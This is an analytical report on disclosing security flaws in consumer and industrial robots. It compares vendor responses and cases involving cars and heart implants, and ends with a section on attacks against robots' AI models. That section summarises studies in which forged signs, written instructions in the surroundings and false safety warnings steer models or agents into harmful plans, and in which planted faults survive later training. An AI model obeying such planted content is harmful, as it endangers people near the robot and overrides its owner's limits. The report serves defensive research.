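Laflamme had discovered the cloud mistake in May. Unitree fixed it between 1 July and 6 August 2026, according to the timeline in his write-up, which Paganini quotes. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) gives only July. Laflamme's write-up came out on 27 August, and the official record, *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, has the same date. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, but Laflamme has not checked whether it blocks the attack.

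The reports also differ on the reward. Laflamme's timeline records a $5,000 payment on 6 August, with $4,000 for the Bluetooth route and $1,000 for the other. Modern Robotics & A.I. gives a total of $6,700. The $5,000 figure is better documented because it is itemised. Unitree may have paid another $1,700 later or for other findings, but nobody has explained the difference.

By the day of publication, the cloud repair had blocked the exact attack that Laflamme demonstrated, but the flaws in the robot itself remained. According to The Hacker News, an attacker now needed either an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained before the repair. Owners also had no confirmed firmware version to install. If the September date is right, delaying publication by five days would have given them one.

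Laflamme used two robots in one room to test whether the attack could spread. Paganini points out that no one yet knows how far it would spread in a warehouse or on a campus with dozens of robots. CraftedSignal's *Unitree G1 EDU Firmware BLE Authentication Bypass and RCE* (2026) notes that the flaw was not on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities in August, but that was within days of publication.

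### Shark and DJI vacuum cleaners

SharkNinja fixed a flaw in its Shark vacuums without owners having to do anything, but not until a week after the flaw became public. A researcher who calls himself tokay0 had found that an intruder could use the credential inside one vacuum to send commands to others in the same cloud region. The intruder could drive them, watch through the camera on models that had one, and read maps of homes. He tested this only on vacuums he had bought. In 24 hours he counted 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers in one region, and 673,816 of those devices sent replies suggesting they would accept such commands.

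The Hacker News' *Unpatched Shark Vacuum Flaw Could Let Attackers Control Other Vacuums Region-Wide* (2026) gives tokay0's account of the correspondence. He contacted SharkNinja on 1 March and sent details on 11 March. The company acknowledged them the next day and told him on 27 April that they were under review. On 3 July it promised to name a completion date by 10 July. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* reports that it never gave one. tokay0 says the company also played down the severity. He published on 13 July.

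SharkNinja repaired the flaw on 20 July, according to Rogerson's *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (2026). A day later the company told Tom's Hardware that it had "completely addressed" the problem. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) found no public evidence that anyone had attacked customers.

SharkNinja may already have known about the mistake. A second, more recently updated vacuum had the correct permissions, which tokay0 takes as a sign that the company had fixed the problem for newer machines but not older ones (The Hacker News explains his reasoning). CyberInsider's *Millions of Shark robot vacuums vulnerable to remote code execution* instead describes the second vacuum's firmware as older and suggests that the error was introduced later, and only SharkNinja could confirm which account is right.

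According to CyberInsider, tokay0 withheld his exploit code to reduce the risk of abuse. But he explained the method in enough detail for news sites to repeat much of it, so his write-up was nearer to level 5 than level 4 on the seven-level scale of detail. Until the repair, owners' only reliable protection was to disconnect the vacuum, and they could have learned that from a short warning.

Whether publication reduced the danger depends on when SharkNinja would otherwise have repaired the vacuums. If the repair would have come on 20 July anyway, publishing only gave attackers a week with a public method. But a company that had just missed its own deadline could well have needed another 60 days, which would have left the vacuums vulnerable for 67 days after 13 July instead of 7. In that case, publication would have reduced the expected number of attacks unless it multiplied the daily attack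 rate by more than about 9.6 (67 ÷ 7).

Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, found DJI's security flaw by accident while trying to steer his new Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the machine communicated. DJI's servers accepted his credential as if he also owned thousands of other vacuums. He could see live video, hear sound and generate floor plans from roughly 6,700 to 7,000 machines in about 24 countries, according to Particle.news' *DJI Vacuum Vulnerability Gave One Researcher Access to 7,000 Home Robots Worldwide*.

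DJI says it identified the problem itself in late January and repaired it on its servers in early February. When DJI first said the repair was complete, Azdoufal could show that thousands of machines were still responding to him. Tom's Hardware reports that he later received $30,000, six times the documented payment for UniBLEed.

Disclosure policies are written for researchers who set out to look for flaws and know what an embargo is. Azdoufal had only wanted to play with his vacuum. An AI system did much of the technical work, as in the study of three consumer robots. More people are likely to make such discoveries by chance, and some will post a video before they think of contacting the manufacturer.

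### Did publicity change the manufacturers?

Unitree stopped answering one team in the summer of 2025 but answered another within a day that October. UniPwn was published in between, so publicity is an obvious explanation for the change. Laflamme thinks the company was working to rebuild trust after the incident. The timing also fits, since the reporting programme opened 60 days after publication. Unitree had set up its security address before any of this, but that did not lead to a repair.

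Other factors may have led Unitree to launch a channel for reporting flaws. The company was preparing to sell shares in Shanghai at a valuation of about $7 billion, which gave it reason to protect its reputation. AHA! records that the US Congress had learned of the exploit by 25 September. Laflamme asked Unitree for a proper reporting channel on 29 October, and the company launched one 21 days later.

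The share sale cannot be the whole explanation. BeyondMachines says the valuation target was announced in early September 2025, before publication, and Unitree was not answering the researchers at that time. The attention from Congress followed the exploit and was part of the publicity. The most likely explanation is that publicity made security reports matter to a company that by then had a great deal to lose, though the dates alone cannot prove this.

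Other manufacturers also acted after publication. SharkNinja had left its flaw open for more than four months and fixed it a week after publication. Yarbo, which makes robot lawnmowers, set up a security response centre after Makris's findings about its machines became public in May 2026, according to The Verge Today's *Yarbo robot lawn mower hack company update security promise* (2026). Makris said the company was now talking to him, though he had not yet been able to check its changes. Arora and colleagues found that ordinary software vendors also patched sooner once a flaw was disclosed.

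None of this shows that the manufacturers needed a published exploit before they would act. Makris posted the operational keys in July 2025, and Unitree did not visibly respond. It issued its statement after the September release had drawn press coverage. SharkNinja acted within a week although tokay0 withheld his code. The comparison is imperfect because SharkNinja could repair its cloud centrally while Unitree had to change firmware. Even so, these cases support publishing that a flaw exists, who ignored it and what an attacker could do with it more than they support publishing the means to exploit it.

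Makris and Finisterre waited 129 days before publishing, Laflamme waited 121 days for the Go2 flaws, and tokay0 waited 134 days. All three periods were well over the customary 90 days, but only Laflamme had an update from the manufacturer when he published. A longer embargo would have helped in the other two cases only if the manufacturer had used the extra time to address the flaws.

The evidence that Unitree has improved also comes largely from one person, Laflamme. He reported both the Go2 flaws and UniBLEed, and the company paid him for the second report. His dated correspondence is specific enough to take seriously, but it does not show how Unitree treats an unknown researcher who reports an unwelcome finding and has no audience.

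### Advisories with and without a fix

Armed forces and security teams use Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a rugged robot dog. Three Spanish researchers found high-severity flaws in its controller app, and INCIBE published an advisory. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that, because of a missing login check, anyone on the robot's own wireless network could steer it, watch through its cameras and trigger its emergency stop. It also reports that a second flaw lets an intruder join the real operator's session unnoticed, and that a third can lock the operator out.

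The advisory includes no exploit, but naming a flaw this simple helps a competent attacker. A private warning might have worked here, because Ghost Robotics presumably knows its customers and, under Swire's model, a public notice has little benefit for users who have a chain of command. But that would depend on the manufacturer passing the warning on, and the public record does not show whether Ghost Robotics replied to anyone.

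Hellohas Robotics, by contrast, said it had already notified every user and updated every affected product when a Japanese vulnerability notice about its robots was published on 31 July 2026 (JVN, 2026), according to JVN iPedia's *JVNDB-2026-026400* (2026). One of the flaws let an attacker connect without identification and operate the robot. Another came from a bought-in component and had been public since 2021. If the company's claim is accurate, owners were safe before the public could read about the flaws in these robots, and the notice mainly helped other manufacturers that use the same component. Nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed the claim, which is easier to believe of a small fleet than of robots sold in shops.

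### Ecovacs and the question of cause

Only the Ecovacs case includes known attacks by strangers. In May 2024, intruders took over Ecovacs vacuums in several American cities, and some used the speakers to shout abuse at the owners. In August, the researchers Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke presented flaws in Ecovacs robots at DEF CON, including one that let a stranger nearby take control by Bluetooth. News of the May attacks spread in October.

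The intrusions reported in October took place three months before the August talk, so the intruders cannot have learned anything from it.

Earlier research is harder to rule out as a source for the intruders. In a December 2023 talk, Giese and Luedtke had shown that an intruder could bypass the PIN protecting the camera's remote view. Ecovacs attributed the intrusions to passwords customers had reused from other services. A reused password would let someone into an account, but the PIN should still have kept them from using the camera. The intruders may have learned the bypass from the talk or found it themselves, since the weakness was simple. No public evidence establishes that they used the published work.

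ECOVACS now has formal rules for handling reports of security flaws. Repair time depends on a flaw's severity and complexity, but when a repair has to wait for a new software version, the company decides the timing case by case. A researcher who reports such a flaw therefore still has to set her own deadline.

### Why the absence of known attacks proves little

Eight of the nine cases have no known misuse, but eight cases are too few to rule out a substantial risk. Even if they were a random sample and every attack had come to light, finding no misuse would be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with up to 31% of publications leading to misuse.

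Not every attack becomes public. If the public learned of only one in ten cases of misuse, there would be a 43% chance of hearing of none even if all eight publications had led to attacks (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). The one-in-ten figure is an assumption, because nobody has measured how often attacks on robots go unnoticed.

Attacks on robots may often go unnoticed. The Ecovacs owners noticed because they heard shouting from their vacuums, but they would probably have missed an intruder who only watched through the camera. An attack that makes a robot suddenly drive into a wall looks like a malfunction, and few households keep records that could show the difference. CISA adds a flaw to its list only when there is evidence that someone has exploited it, so the list leaves out flaws exploited only in attacks that nobody recognises.

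The cases are not a random sample either. Four of the nine involve one manufacturer, and Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. Conflicts also leave a longer public record than cooperation. There may be no public record at all when a manufacturer quietly repairs a flaw after a private report, or when a researcher gives up after three unanswered emails. The table therefore cannot show how often either approach succeeds.

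Several of the publications are also recent. By early December 2026, the Vision 60 advisory had been public for only a short time, and the UniBLEed write-up for a little over three months. Attacks on Unitree robots that never receive an update could still begin years from now.

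## What did withholding detail achieve for cars and medical implants?

The robot cases are too recent to show whether withholding detail protects anyone over a machine's working life, but cars and heart implants have a longer record. In four cases between 2008 and 2016, researchers, a court or an investor withheld some details of an attack, and the outcomes are now public.

### The heart device study of 2008

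An implantable cardioverter defibrillator (ICD) monitors the heart and delivers an electric shock when the rhythm becomes dangerous. Doctors adjust it by radio, using an external machine called a programmer. In *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators* (2008), Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues studied one Medtronic model that had been on the US market since 2003. They found that a stranger with the right radio equipment could read the patient's name and diagnosis, change the therapy settings and make the device deliver a shock. An attacker might also be able to drain its battery. They tested only within a few centimetres of the device and did not try to extend the range.

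The researchers left out technical details so that nobody could use the article as a guide to attacking ICDs. They also left out the examples security papers usually give of how an attacker might harm a victim, because health is a sensitive subject for many people. Omitting those examples did more to avoid frightening patients than to protect them from attackers.

Engineers could still learn a lot from the paper. Halperin and colleagues named the missing protections, suggested a remedy or a direction for each flaw, and built prototypes of three defences that draw no power from the implant's battery. One of them sounds an alarm the patient can hear. They also explained that a defence that locks out strangers may lock out an emergency doctor. Robot makers face a similar conflict with emergency commands.

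A capable team could probably have rebuilt what the paper omitted. The radio equipment was general-purpose, although Kevin Fu, one of the researchers, said in SC Magazine's *Pacemakers vulnerable to attack* that the work had taken a fairly skilled team. Using a programmer was easier. Those the researchers tested had no technical safeguard against unauthorised use, so anyone who got hold of one could change a patient's settings without reading the paper. The omission mainly kept out people in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone who had no programmer.

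Patients bore the remaining risk. They could not repair the implant themselves, and replacing it meant surgery. According to DOTmed, Halperin and colleagues knew of no patient harmed by a deliberate attack, and they stressed that their findings should not put anyone off a device that a doctor recommended. More detail would have given these patients no extra protection, so withholding it did them little harm.

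The study did not quickly improve security across the industry. Nine years later, the security firm WhiteScope reported flaws in the heart-device systems of four major vendors (Mezher, 2017, *ICD and Pacemaker Ecosystems Vulnerable to Hacks*). Fuller publication might have put more pressure on manufacturers, but new implants take years to develop, and patients would have been exposed in the meantime.

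### Volkswagen and the Megamos Crypto chip

An immobiliser stops a car's engine from starting unless the car recognises a chip in the key. Many Audi, Fiat, Honda, Volkswagen and Volvo models used a chip called Megamos Crypto. Roel Verdult, Flavio Garcia and Barış Ege found three ways to recover its secret cryptographic key and told the chip's manufacturer in November 2012. They planned to publish in August 2013.

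Volkswagen learned of the paper only on 23 May 2013, according to a critique by Robert Carolina and Kenneth Paterson quoted in barnoldlaw (2013). The company went to the English High Court. On 25 June, before any full trial, the court granted an interim injunction that barred the researchers from publishing key sections of the paper.

Mr Justice Birss had to consider whether the claimants would probably win at trial. Under English law, people can generally buy a product and take it apart to learn how it works. But the researchers had extracted the chip's secret algorithm from Tango Programmer, a car-key programming product that cost about €1,000. The judge thought that its maker had probably obtained the algorithm improperly and that the researchers should have realised this. (York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al* also says that he found the software legitimate, which is hard to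 reconcile with the result.) He then weighed academic free speech against "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars" (Associated Press, 2013) and decided in favour of security.

He also harshly criticised the researchers' conduct, dismissing their appeal to "responsible disclosure" as a self-justifying mantra. Carolina and Paterson reply that he missed the purpose of a disclosure deadline, which is to stop a manufacturer from delaying indefinitely. They say the usual wait before publishing a hardware flaw is six months, and the researchers had allowed nine. However, for most of that time only the chip's manufacturer had received the warning. A carmaker that hears of a flaw less than three months before publication has good reason to ask for more time, even if its supplier is to blame.

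The researchers and their university withheld more than the court required. ITPro's *VW gets High Court to ban scientists from revealing luxury car security* reports that Volkswagen had proposed a redacted version, which the researchers declined, and that the University of Birmingham then postponed publishing the paper in any form. Verdult still gave a conference talk that August, but left out the technical core. Verdult, Garcia and Ege (2013) also published a digital fingerprint of the finished paper, which revealed none of its contents but would let them prove later what they had written. A researcher who withholds a robot exploit could do the same.

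The full paper, *Dismantling Megamos Crypto* (2015), came out in August 2015, two years late. The parties had agreed to remove one sentence, according to Bitdefender's *Silenced for two years by Volkswagen, car hackers reveal their paper* (2015). According to its abstract, the paper still describes the cipher and the authentication protocol in full detail.

The benefit of the delay depends on which of the three attacks is considered. Verdult and colleagues understood that measures had been taken against two of them, which relied on badly configured chips. The third exploited the cipher's design, a weakness that only a new cipher could remove. Carmakers had two years to put better chips, which cost at most a dollar more each, in new models, but it is unclear how many did, and cars already on the road kept the old chip.

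Meanwhile, their owners were at risk without knowing it. Knowledgeable owners with a suitable reader could have applied a simple remedy for one of the attacks, but the instructions were in the unpublished paper. Owners could also have been more careful about handing their keys to a parking attendant, since the attacks required access to both the key and the car.

Thieves, however, could have obtained the algorithm without the researchers. Bitdefender reports that the software containing it had been online since 2009. The court heard that analysing the chip directly would cost about €50,000, roughly the price of one of the luxury cars that used the chip. Local police had told the researchers about unexplained car thefts in which they suspected electronic devices were used, although this does not prove that anyone had broken Megamos Crypto. The injunction probably kept a convenient description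 from less skilled thieves. But if removing one sentence was enough in 2015, a similar compromise in 2013 could have let owners learn of the flaw two years earlier.

The case may also have discouraged other research, as Carolina and Paterson predicted at the time. *Above the Parapets* describes a 2026 study by Sunoo Park and Daniel Thomas that uses researchers' own experiences to examine how legal risk deters good-faith security work.

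### The Jeep that two researchers controlled from a distance

In July 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took remote control of a Jeep Cherokee while a journalist from *Wired* was driving it. They gained access through the car's entertainment system, which accepted connections over the Sprint mobile network without authenticating them.

Fiat Chrysler had known about the weakness for a long time. A tester working for an outside company identified it in January 2014, according to FCA US (2015), the group's American business. Miller and Valasek found it independently and reported it that October, so secrecy had not prevented rediscovery even within nine months. Their timeline, in IOActive (2015), shows how the warnings became more serious:

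| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2014 | The researchers report the exposed service |
| March 2015 | They report that they can send commands to the car's controls, and announce a talk for August |
| May 2015 | They report that the attack works over the mobile network, and not only over Wi-Fi |
| 16 July 2015 | Fiat Chrysler releases a software update |
| 21 July 2015 | *Wired* publishes its story |
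| 23–24 July 2015 | Sprint blocks the route, and Fiat Chrysler recalls about 1.4 million vehicles |

Nine months of private discussion thus produced an update, but owners had to copy it to a memory stick or visit a mechanic to install it, a process Fortune (2015) criticized. According to Dark Reading's *Car Hacking Shifts Into High Gear*, the notice described the update as an improvement to the radio and did not mention security, so an owner whose radio worked well had no obvious reason to install it. Leaving out the security purpose kept drivers from learning that they needed the update, and it did nothing to stop an attacker who already knew the flaw.

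The most effective measure was a network block, which FCA US's *Statement* (2015) dates to 23 July, two days after the story, and says required no action from customers or dealers. Fiat Chrysler had known since May that attackers could get in through the mobile network. It had tested the block by the time it announced it, so it may already have been preparing it when the story ran, but the timing strongly suggests that publicity sped up the work. Miller told The Christian Science Monitor that a conference talk and a news story are what make companies "really do something".

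The publicity led to the recall before Miller and Valasek released the operational detail in a long technical paper in August. The paper included code and much else that an attacker could use, but they withheld the altered firmware that carried commands from the entertainment system to the car's controls. Fiat Chrysler still objected to releasing any "how-to information", in a statement quoted by Sophos.

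Another skilled team could have rebuilt the missing firmware, though not easily. The US government's advisory, ICS-CERT's *Harman-Kardon Uconnect Vulnerability* (2015), rated a working exploit as difficult to make and reported no known public exploits. CERT/CC points out that academic researchers had taken remote control of a car by 2011. Insurance Journal's *Staged Hacking Shows Vulnerability of Connected Vehicles* (2015) notes that an earlier academic team had kept both its method and the manufacturer's name secret, which put less pressure on the industry. Miller and Valasek named the car and showed what could happen to it, which seems to have mattered more than the code.

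After the network block, an attacker had to be close to an unpatched vehicle. The missing firmware therefore protected drivers from a much smaller danger than it would have done a month earlier. It still had some value, because the repairs took a long time, as NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016) and its successor of 2017 record. (NHTSA is the US road safety regulator.)

| Report filed | Vehicles repaired | Share of the recall |
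|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 537,305 | 37.9% |
| January 2016 | 967,732 | 68.3% |
| April 2016 | 1,058,533 | 74.7% |
| July 2016 | 1,134,759 | 80.1% |
| October 2016 | 1,359,882 | 96.0% |
| January 2017 | 1,391,145 | 98.2% |
| July 2017 | 1,397,612 | 98.6% |

Between the first two reports, the unrepaired share fell by about half, from 62% to 32%, which matches the 90-day pace assumed for the illustrative robot fleet. Repairs then slowed, and half a year later 20% of the vehicles were still unrepaired. The sudden rise in the repaired share in autumn 2016 may reflect a new repair campaign or a change in counting. Either way, a robot maker without dealers or a legal duty to contact owners should not expect to repair 98% of its robots.

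Miller and Valasek released all their research in May 2017, according to Hackaday's *Car Security Experts Dump All Their Research and Vulnerabilities Online* (2017). By then fewer than 26,000 of the recalled vehicles lacked the repair. During the nearly two years they withheld the most dangerous part, the number of vehicles it could harm fell by more than a million. Nobody has reported a malicious attack, but the network block, the difficulty of the work and a lack of interest among criminals could each explain that.

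### St. Jude Medical and the short seller

In August 2016 the investment firm Muddy Waters published claims that heart devices made by St. Jude Medical had serious security flaws. Muddy Waters was a short seller and had bet that the company's share price would fall. The findings came from MedSec, a security research firm that stood to earn more if the bet paid off. MedSec had not told St. Jude first, and argued that the company would have covered up a private report. St. Jude denied the claims and sued.

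Muddy Waters left out a working proof of concept, saying it could endanger patients. Halperin and colleagues had given the same reason, and it was sound. But the omission also made it hard for doctors to judge whether the flaws could stop a device from doing its medical job. Unlike Halperin and colleagues, who had nothing to gain from exaggerating, Muddy Waters profited from alarm, and readers could not check how much of that alarm the withheld evidence justified.

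Short selling also encourages disclosure before a fix is ready. A bug bounty rewards a researcher for helping the manufacturer, but a short seller earns less if a fix is available when the news comes out. Patients therefore learned of the danger before they could do much about it. Some might have stopped using their home monitors, losing a medical benefit to avoid an unlikely attack.

The central claim nevertheless proved correct. In January 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) confirmed flaws in the home monitoring system, and the manufacturer released a fix. Abbott, which had by then bought St. Jude, provided updates for the pacemakers in August 2017 and for the ICDs in April 2018. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* estimates that, without a software fix, 465,000 patients would have been at risk while waiting for replacement implants.

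In a study that the same article cites, only 25% of patients received the update at their next clinic visit, with no pacing failures. At that rate, about 349,000 of the 465,000 patients would have left without it. Their doctors may have had good reasons, since a physician has to install the update in hospital, and a cardiologist at The University of Kansas Health System considers the risk of causing a new pacing problem far greater than that of a security breach. Publishing an exploit could have changed that balance by making an attack more likely, but it would not have made the update safer.

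MedSec's fear of delay was reasonable given how Fiat Chrysler had behaved. But MedSec could have given the FDA the full evidence and set a deadline, which would have protected patients and let someone independent check the claims. The same conflict could arise with robots, now that Unitree and other makers are attracting investors. A researcher with a financial stake should disclose it and let an outside laboratory or coordinator see whatever the public report leaves out.

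### How regulators handle reports now

Since 2023, US law has required makers of connected medical devices to include a plan for coordinated disclosure when they apply to sell a new product. The FDA also holds manufacturers responsible for security updates, and usually treats these as routine changes that need no further review. Device makers can therefore avoid a delay that robot makers face when a software change requires a new safety assessment.

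The FDA's public notices concentrate on what patients and doctors can do. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* (2026) describes the April 2018 notice on Abbott's implantable defibrillators, which combined the security fix with a new warning of rapid battery drain. The warning gave doctors a medical reason to install the update. For devices that could not take it, the notice included the option of switching off the radio. Fiat Chrysler's notice also presented its update as an improvement, but the FDA stated openly that the software closed a security hole.

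CISA publishes medical advisories in a separate series. *Cybersecurity requirements for medical devices in the EU and US* (2025) uses these advisories to test whether European and American guidance would have prevented ten important flaws, and to look for gaps in the guidance. Published flaws can thus improve the rules for future devices, and this kind of test needs only each flaw's cause and consequence. However, new flaws continue to appear. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion* (2026) lists a 2022 flaw that could have let an attacker take over a Medtronic insulin pump by radio.

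Carmakers face stricter legal requirements. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, notify owners and regularly file figures on repairs. NHTSA can also check whether a recall is adequate, and it opened its own inquiry into the Jeep recall. NHTSA (2015) records no crashes or injuries from the flaw. In the European Union, all new cars since July 2024 have had to comply with a United Nations regulation that requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles for attacks and new flaws, and to respond to them.

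### What a small robot maker can copy

Most robot makers have no such regulator. CISA could publish an advisory on the Universal Robots arm, but it could not order a recall or require the company to count the repaired machines. A start-up may also have no safety department and no dealers to install an update.

Robot disclosures can follow the order of events that made the Jeep case turn out well. The company first closes any attack route through its cloud or a mobile network, then helps owners update their machines. The researcher can publish much more detail once the first step is done. A flaw in a robot's own radio is closer to the implantable defibrillator case, where withholding detail was one of the few protections patients had.

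The Megamos case shows why a report should go to everyone who can act on it. A researcher who finds a flaw in a motor controller should tell both its supplier and the manufacturer of the robot that uses it, ideally on the same day. Otherwise the manufacturer may hear of the flaw shortly before publication and turn to its lawyers. Lawfare argues that companies that treat researchers as adversaries encourage them to stay silent or publish without warning, and that this does more harm now that AI speeds up the discovery of flaws.

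Researchers should also be careful about signing disclosure agreements. In *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure*, Schneier endorses Kendra Albert's warning that these agreements can silence researchers while companies leave the flaws unfixed. A robot maker that wants an exploit withheld could instead offer to publish quarterly figures on how many robots have received the update. Miller and Valasek were able to follow such figures for cars in NHTSA's reports. Without them, a robotics researcher cannot tell when enough robots have been updated to stop withholding the exploit.

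## Can a weakness in a robot's AI model be fixed before it is published?

Most of the flaws described so far, such as the inspection robot's missing identity check, had a specific cause that an engineer could correct. Suppose the inspection robot's maker adds a vision-language-action model so that the robot can follow spoken instructions and read signs. The researcher finds that a misleading sign can send the robot into an area its owner has closed. She can report this like any other vulnerability, but the engineers may find nothing in the code to correct.

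### Why a model's weakness is not an ordinary bug

Unlike an ordinary software bug, a weakness in a trained model can't be fixed by changing particular lines of code, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training. Attackers also often exploit behaviour the robot needs. An inspection robot, for example, has to read signs, and a forged sign can carry the same words as a genuine one. According to Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, the hard part is deciding whether a piece of information has the authority to change what the robot does.

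The maker also cannot just ban dangerous commands. Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* that "move forward" may be safe in open space and catastrophic near a cliff or a person. Defences designed for chatbots look for harmful text, so they often fail in robots.

Researchers have known about the problem since at least 2024, when a team at the University of Pennsylvania got robots controlled by language models to carry out harmful actions. The study's first author, quoted by Penn Engineering, argued that once you know a system's weaknesses, you can test it and even train it to avoid them. George Pappas, senior author of a later, less hopeful paper in *Science Robotics*, told Penn Today that there had been substantial progress in this respect with chatbots but not with robots.

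It is also hard to tell when a model has been fixed. Coordinated disclosure normally assumes that an attack either works or doesn't, but *FLARE-AI* (2026) notes that models have no distinct exploited and non-exploited states. In a robot simulation, *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) found that one attack on one model succeeded in 61 of 100 runs. After only five runs, it had appeared to succeed every time.

Small tests can also make a repair look more effective than it is. If a repair cuts an attack's success rate to 5%, five runs have a 77% chance of showing no successes (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). With 100 runs, that chance is below 1%. A researcher testing a manufacturer's repair to a robot's AI model therefore needs many more attempts than she would to confirm that a missing identity check had been added, and even then she can report only that the attack succeeds less often.

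However, some attacks on AI models have an ordinary fix. Dorzhiev also fed false sensor readings to the model through ROS 2, and the model treated them as real every time. The attack works only on a network where any program can publish messages, which ROS 2's authentication prevents. The robot's maker can turn on authentication without changing the model.

### What retraining and filtering achieve

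If the weakness is in the model itself, its developer can train it on examples of the attack. Rashid and Dasu (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks*, tried this on an open-weight model that answers questions about pictures, after finding a way to present harmful pictures that its safety training did not cover. They compared retraining with a filter that screens pictures before they reach the model.

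| Protection | Basic attack succeeds | Attack prepared on another model succeeds | Harmless tasks answered correctly | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 55.7% | 79.7% | 0.8% |
| Retraining | 44.5% | 45.0% | 76.8% | 1.4% |
| Filter | 17.2% | 6.4% | 33.1% | 8.8% |

Retraining did little damage to normal use, but the attacks still worked almost half the time. The filter stopped most attacks, but it also made the model get two thirds of harmless tasks wrong. A robot that depended on such a filter would lose much of its ability to interpret its camera images.

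A large developer may be able to get better results from retraining than Rashid and Dasu did. They used 1,000 labelled examples, whereas commercial safety training typically uses 10,000 to 80,000. People have to label those examples, so covering every variation of an attack is expensive. Rashid and Dasu avoided much of that cost by reusing each label for several versions of a picture, and the retrained model also resisted some versions that were not in its training data. But nobody has yet shown that a larger run would bring the attack's success rate close to zero.

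After paying to retrain a robot's model, the maker has to test the robot's movements again, because retraining can change how the model behaves in situations unrelated to the attack.

Simpler repairs sometimes work much better. Zendel, Levy and colleagues found in *Voluntary Servitude* (2026) that false safety warnings on web pages could steer AI agents towards an attacker's choice. They added one instruction to look for independent support before rejecting an option on safety grounds. Across 450 answers from three models, the attack's success rate fell from 68.4% to 3.6%, with no retraining.

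However, the attackers in that test did not know about the instruction or try to get around it, and the agents were recommending travel services. The instruction also makes an agent wait for confirmation when a true warning comes from a single source. That delay may be acceptable when choosing a tour guide, but it is dangerous if a robot waits for a second person to shout "stop".

Filters that look for known attacks have a similar limitation. Dorzhiev's filter blocked all the familiar attacks but let through 58 of 570 disguised attempts. Two of the 19 disguises accounted for all 58. A developer could quickly block those two, but someone could then write a new disguise that gets through.

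### Downloaded and rented models

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them. It can release a better version, but robot makers may keep using the old one, and attackers can study their own copies for as long as they like. Adapting a downloaded model to a particular robot may not remove a weakness. Liu and colleagues list a 2026 attack in which a hidden fault planted in a vision-language-action model survived later training.

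Attacks can also transfer between models. Rashid and Dasu prepared attacks on one model that worked on others, including commercial models whose weights they could not see. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, found that misleading written instructions in a robot's surroundings could make all six models they tested plan harmful actions. When one developer fixes its model, other developers' models therefore remain exposed, and announcing the fix may draw attention to them.

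An attack that works on one model does not always work on another. Of the five models Dorzhiev tested, the smallest and one of the largest were vulnerable to every basic attack, while two mid-sized ones completely resisted one type but failed every time against the other two. A robot maker might be able to avoid a particular attack by changing models, but it would have to test the replacement, because a model's size does not predict whether it will resist.

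Many robot makers will rent a model from another company and reach it over the internet. These makers usually cannot inspect the model's weights or retrain it, as Liu and colleagues note. They can change the instructions they send, limit the robot's speed and the areas it may enter, or check each planned movement with separate software. The model's owner can retrain it for every customer at once, but may know nothing about the robot and so see "move forward" as a harmless sentence. An update that suits the owner's other customers could also change how the robot behaves, so the robot's maker needs to know about it.

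### Who should receive the report?

CERT/CC found no obvious recipient for its notice about image classifiers. Choosing a recipient is easier for a particular robot, because the researcher can start with the company that decides what the model's output is allowed to move. She should also try the same attack on the model outside the robot, if she can identify the model.

| What she finds | Who should hear | What they can change |
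|---|---|---|
| The robot carries out a plan that other safeguards should have stopped | The robot's maker | Limits on movement, and checks between the plan and the motors |
| The model fails in the same way outside the robot | The model's developer and the robot's maker | Training and filters; the robot's own safeguards |
| Models from several developers fail | Each developer and, through a coordinator, other robot makers | The same measures, for each product |
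| False data reaches the model over an unprotected network | The robot's maker and the integrator, plus the middleware project if its default settings are to blame | Authentication and network settings |

A researcher who can't identify the model can ask the robot's maker to forward the report to the model's supplier by an agreed date. The Megamos case showed the risk of a report reaching only one company in the supply chain.

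A researcher's own contacts are not enough to distribute a report that affects several models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that label each report with the models it affects, so that companies can subscribe to the labels they need. A robot maker could subscribe to the label for the model in its product without publicly revealing which model it uses. FLARE-AI points to Vultron, a formal protocol for coordinating disclosure among many parties, but says the existing system has little precedent for many cases involving machine learning.

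Telling more companies also makes an embargo harder to keep. Zendel and colleagues notified the providers of six models, four browser agents and two attack detectors, about eleven companies in all. If each company had a 2% chance of leaking the report during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak would be about 20% (1 − 0.98¹¹). The 2% is invented, but Laflamme's Go2 report leaked even though only one manufacturer was involved. Researchers can limit the damage from a leak by describing the weakness and its consequence in the first message and sending attack examples only to companies that are ready to test them.

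### How many defences exist?

Liu and colleagues collected studies, up to 15 August 2026, of robots and other embodied systems that use large AI models. Among studies directly about these systems, they found 50 attacks and 36 defences, or about 1.4 attacks for every defence. Their full counts are closer, at 58 attack records and 61 defence records, because they include 22 defences from neighbouring fields, such as autonomous driving, but only three such attacks.

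The balance also varies between parts of the robot. One study can count in several rows of this selection.

| Part of the system | Attack records | Defence records |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and other sensors | 29 | 20 |
| User instructions | 15 | 8 |
| Signs and objects in the surroundings | 10 | 5 |
| Middleware, networks and outside services | 6 | 2 |
| Communication between robots | 4 | 4 |
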